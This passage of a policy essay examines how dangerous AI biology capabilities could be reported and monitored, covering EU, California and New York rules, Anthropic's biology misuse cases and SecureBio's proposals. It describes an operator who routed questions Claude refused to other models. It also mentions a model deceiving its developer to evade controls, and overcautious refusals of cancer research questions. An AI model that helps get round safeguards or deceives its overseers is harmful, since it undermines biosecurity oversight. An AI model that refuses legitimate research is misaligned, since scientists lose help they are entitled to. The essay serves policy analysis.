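Both works recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow set of serious events. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four Stanford researchers behind the first also worked on the second. The advice makes sense for harms, but it could exclude most of the evidence discussed here. Bommasani and colleagues define reportable events by "realized harm or other unintended/detrimental outcomes". An unexpected success might count as unintended, but their examples are injuries, damage and financial loss. *Designing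 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews nine safety-critical industries, is also limited to incidents that affect safety or rights. A short list of designated capabilities would keep the criteria narrow while allowing successes to be reported.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Suppose a student with no laboratory training follows a model's instructions and produces a harmless virus in her first month. She has hurt nobody and broken no law. Biosecurity specialists would still want to know, but almost no current rule would require anyone to tell them.

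The EU AI Act places special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. *Art. 55* requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A serious incident means something like a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so the student's virus would not count as one.

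Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies must also track near misses, situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, though a harmless virus probably isn't a near miss either.

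The code does have one duty that could apply, which is to keep the AI Office informed about a model's risks. Before a company releases a model, it must give the office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's large-scale risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has good reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for example because the model's capabilities have changed materially. It must also gather information about capabilities after release, and the code suggests methods such as user feedback and anonymous reporting channels. So if the company had told the AI Office that novices couldn't make a virus with its model, and then heard about the student, it would have to send an update.

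This seems to be the closest any current rule comes to requiring a report of a harmless capability. The student still doesn't have to tell anyone, and the company decides how hard to look. A capability such as rescuing camellias doesn't count, because it has no bearing on large-scale risks. The public may see only a summary.

The Commission's power to enforce these duties, including by recalling a model, was due to begin on August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Article 73 of the Act has a separate incident rule for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and education.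 The amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). Members of the public can also report incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident before passing the law, so that they count only if they cause harm. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the law's list of incidents doesn't include anything like the student's virus.

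SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, whether or not any harm has occurred. They must do this every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. If the student had been an employee trying out an unreleased model, her virus might have appeared in one of these assessments. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025)), and reports of dangerous capabilities would need the same protection.

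New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Before it was signed, MultiState (2025) described it as similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with agreed amendments and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act probably won't cover harmless demonstrations either.

At the federal level, companies have made voluntary commitments. In an early set from July 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would test their models before release and publish the capabilities and limitations of each major new one. That promise covers what a company knows when it releases a model, so it wouldn't require the company to report the student's virus afterwards.

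| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a harmless demonstration count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No |
| EU code, incident reports | Serious harm, disruption or cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU code, Model Report | Good reason to doubt that risks are acceptable | A reasonable time | Yes, if it undermines the company's explanation |
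| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | No |
| SB 53, internal use | Regular assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months | Possibly, if it happened inside the company |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | Probably not |

### Five biology projects in Anthropic's records

A developer can find things in its logs that no user would report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

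In the first case, Claude's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. This research could help vaccine developers but could also produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. In May 2026, it banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies.

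This did not stop the research. The platform's operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit the virus project's results. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse were sent to other companies' models.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given mostly clerical help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two projects concerned venoms and toxins, and their stated aims were largely medical.

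These cases are better evidence of who wants to use Claude than of what it can do. Anthropic saw plans and drafts and estimated the uplift itself, and outsiders can't check those estimates without the details it withheld. An independent institute could read the full records in confidence and say whether it agrees with the estimates.

The cases also show that a monitor will rarely be able to prove intent. Anthropic had weeks of conversations in the bird flu case and still couldn't say what the work was ultimately for. It could ban the accounts because the users had broken its rules on where Claude is available, which is much easier to establish. A scientist with the same project in a permitted country would not have broken that rule.

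Flagging users by their institution would also catch a lot of harmless work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that companies should offer advanced biology only to trusted users and keep enough data to detect misuse. These measures are sensible but limited, because several of the researchers seem to have held genuine scientific posts, and checking that someone works at a laboratory doesn't reveal what the laboratory will do with the results.

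### Five responses and the evidence each needs

A monitoring body should be able to act on a weak report without treating it as proven. The following scale is a proposal, and no regulator uses it.

| Response | Evidence needed first | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | One report from a real person, naming the model and the task | An hour of the reporter's time |
| Replaying the task on several models | A designated capability, or several similar reports, with enough detail to repeat the task | A few days of specialist work |
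| Targeted laboratory trial | The model gives the advice repeatedly, and older models and search engines don't | Months of work |
| Tighter access | A positive trial, or a strong replay if the possible harm is catastrophic | Legitimate scientists lose help |
| Notice to authorities | A strong replay for a confidential warning; a trial or signs of misuse for a request to intervene | Officials may overreact |

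The early steps matter because most reports will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the body receives 1,000 reports a year of possibly dangerous capabilities, and 20 of them are true. Follow-up questions might eliminate 80% of the false reports and lose two of the true ones, leaving 18 true and 196 false. If replaying the tasks eliminates 90% of the remaining false reports and loses two more true ones, 16 true and about 20 false are left. If the body restricted a model after every first report, it would be wrong 98% of the time. If it waited until after the replays, it would still be wrong more than half the time.

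A replay should include the model in the report, its predecessor, its main competitors and at least one open-weight model. If the new model gives the crucial advice in nine of ten sessions and the old one in one of ten, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because equally good models would show a gap that large only about once in 1,000 such comparisons. If the open-weight model does just as well, restricting the others will achieve little, and the effort should go into defences instead, such as better screening by companies that sell DNA.

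The laboratory trial can use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, as Active Site's did. It can also be smaller, because the body is looking for a large effect. A trial needs about 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 30%. It would still take weeks or months and would probably miss a smaller effect.

It may therefore be right to tighten access before the trial ends. Let p be the probability that the capability is real, q the chance that someone would misuse a real capability while the trial runs, and H the harm that would result. If tighter access prevents a share r of that harm and costs science an amount C, it is worthwhile when

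p × q × r × H > C

Suppose the harm would be $100 billion, the restriction would prevent half of it, and the cost to science is $2 million. If q is 1 in 10,000, the body should act once p exceeds 40%. If q is 1 in 1,000, the threshold falls to 4%. Nobody knows q to within a factor of ten, so the formula can't determine when to act. It does show why a narrow, temporary restriction needs less evidence than a broad, permanent one, because its cost to science, C, is much smaller.

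The restriction should cover only the particular task, leave verified users with access, and expire on a set date unless the trial supports keeping it. Broad filters already hinder useful work. For example, Claude refused to answer some questions about herpesviruses for brain cancer research. Rules for verifying users will also favour large universities unless they give small companies and independent scientists a way to qualify.

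A confidential notice to the government can go out while the trial is still running. It should state what the reporter did, which models passed the replay and what nobody has tested yet, because officials who receive only an alarming conclusion may overreact. If several countries are at risk, someone also has to decide when to involve them. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for escalating an AI incident beyond one country, and they propose eight. Their criteria cover incidents, so a harmless demonstration would need separate ones.

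### SecureBio's case for preparing early

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* uses a recent episode to show what happens when no one has agreed on what steps to take. Anthropic first gave selected companies and agencies access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in important software, so that they could repair their systems. Two months later it released Claude Fable to the public, and officials feared that users would get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted the restrictions.

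SecureBio argues that governments would be even less prepared for a comparable jump in biology. An AI system can attack a computer directly, so specialists had a fairly clear idea of what a dangerous cyber capability would look like. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so the danger is more likely to grow gradually than to appear at one obvious threshold.

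It therefore recommends putting three measures in place beforehand. The US government would require independent biology tests for any model it buys or uses, and developers who submit to testing and fix the problems it reveals would get some protection from lawsuits. Evaluators would agree on standard tests so that scores for different models can be compared. Companies would not offer advanced biological capabilities to unverified users by default.

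The first two proposals would greatly help a monitoring body. SecureBio says that companies now often decide what outsiders may test, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings. A ready-made set of tests would let a monitor replay a suspicious task within days. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument holds even if the monitor uses tests built by others.

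Test scores alone aren't enough to decide when to restrict a model. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks, and a reader's comment under the article asks how a higher score would prove that a non-expert is more dangerous in a real laboratory. The question is fair, because models that beat most virologists on written questions gave novices no clear advantage on the main laboratory outcome in Active Site's trial. The index can also fall when a company adds refusals, even if the underlying model has improved. A high score is a good reason to run a trial, but it is strong enough evidence for restricting all unverified users only if "advanced" covers a short list of tasks and not most of biology. SecureBio leaves open who should declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should follow.

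### Whether the warning would come too late

The main objection to monitoring after release is that drug monitors learn from people who have already been hurt. American officials suspended RotaShield after 15 reports of bowel obstruction, which was quick by the standards of drug safety. If the first misuse of an AI model could start a pandemic, waiting for even one case is too dangerous. A developer also can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them.

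The best reply is that the first report can come from legitimate work. Far more people want to make vaccines than weapons, and many of the skills are the same, so if a model gives beginners a new ability in virology, an honest student or a small company will probably notice it first. An attacker also needs months in a laboratory, so even a slow warning may arrive in time.

How often it would arrive in time depends on a few rates. Suppose legitimate users demonstrate a capability L times a year and report a share s of those demonstrations, while misuse happens M times a year on average. If these events occur independently and at steady rates, and the monitor needs d years to act on a report, the chance that it acts before the first misuse is

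sL/(sL + M) × e^(−Md)

If there are 50 legitimate demonstrations a year and people report 6% of them, the share of drug reactions reported in the median study, the monitor receives three reports a year. If misuse happens once every ten years on average and the response takes six months, the monitor acts before the misuse 92% of the time. With only two demonstrations a year, the figure falls to 52%.

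These rates are guesses, and for a catastrophe even an 8% chance of being too late is frightening. But without monitoring, the chance of a warning from legitimate users would be lower. The calculation supports using monitoring alongside testing before release, not replacing one with the other.

The reply fails for a capability with almost no peaceful use. If only an attacker would attempt a task, L is close to zero and no honest user will show that the AI can do it. Specialists have to look for such capabilities before release, under tight security and with harmless substitutes.

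Monitoring can also fail because of safeguards. When a model refuses to help honest scientists, they don't learn what it could have done, while a determined attacker may find a way around the refusal. The EU code addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to give independent evaluators a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe. Those evaluators can find abilities that ordinary users won't see.

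After an early warning, a developer can restrict a model on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. A warning about an open-weight model can still lead to better DNA screening, stocks of treatments and a decision not to publish the next version, but these measures take time and none of them removes the capability. Before publishing the weights of a model that might have dangerous biological abilities, a developer should therefore offer it on its own servers, starting with outside evaluators and verified biologists. This stage would have to be long enough for people to finish experiments, which in many areas of biology means at least half a year. The code lists this kind of staged release as a possible safeguard but doesn't require it.
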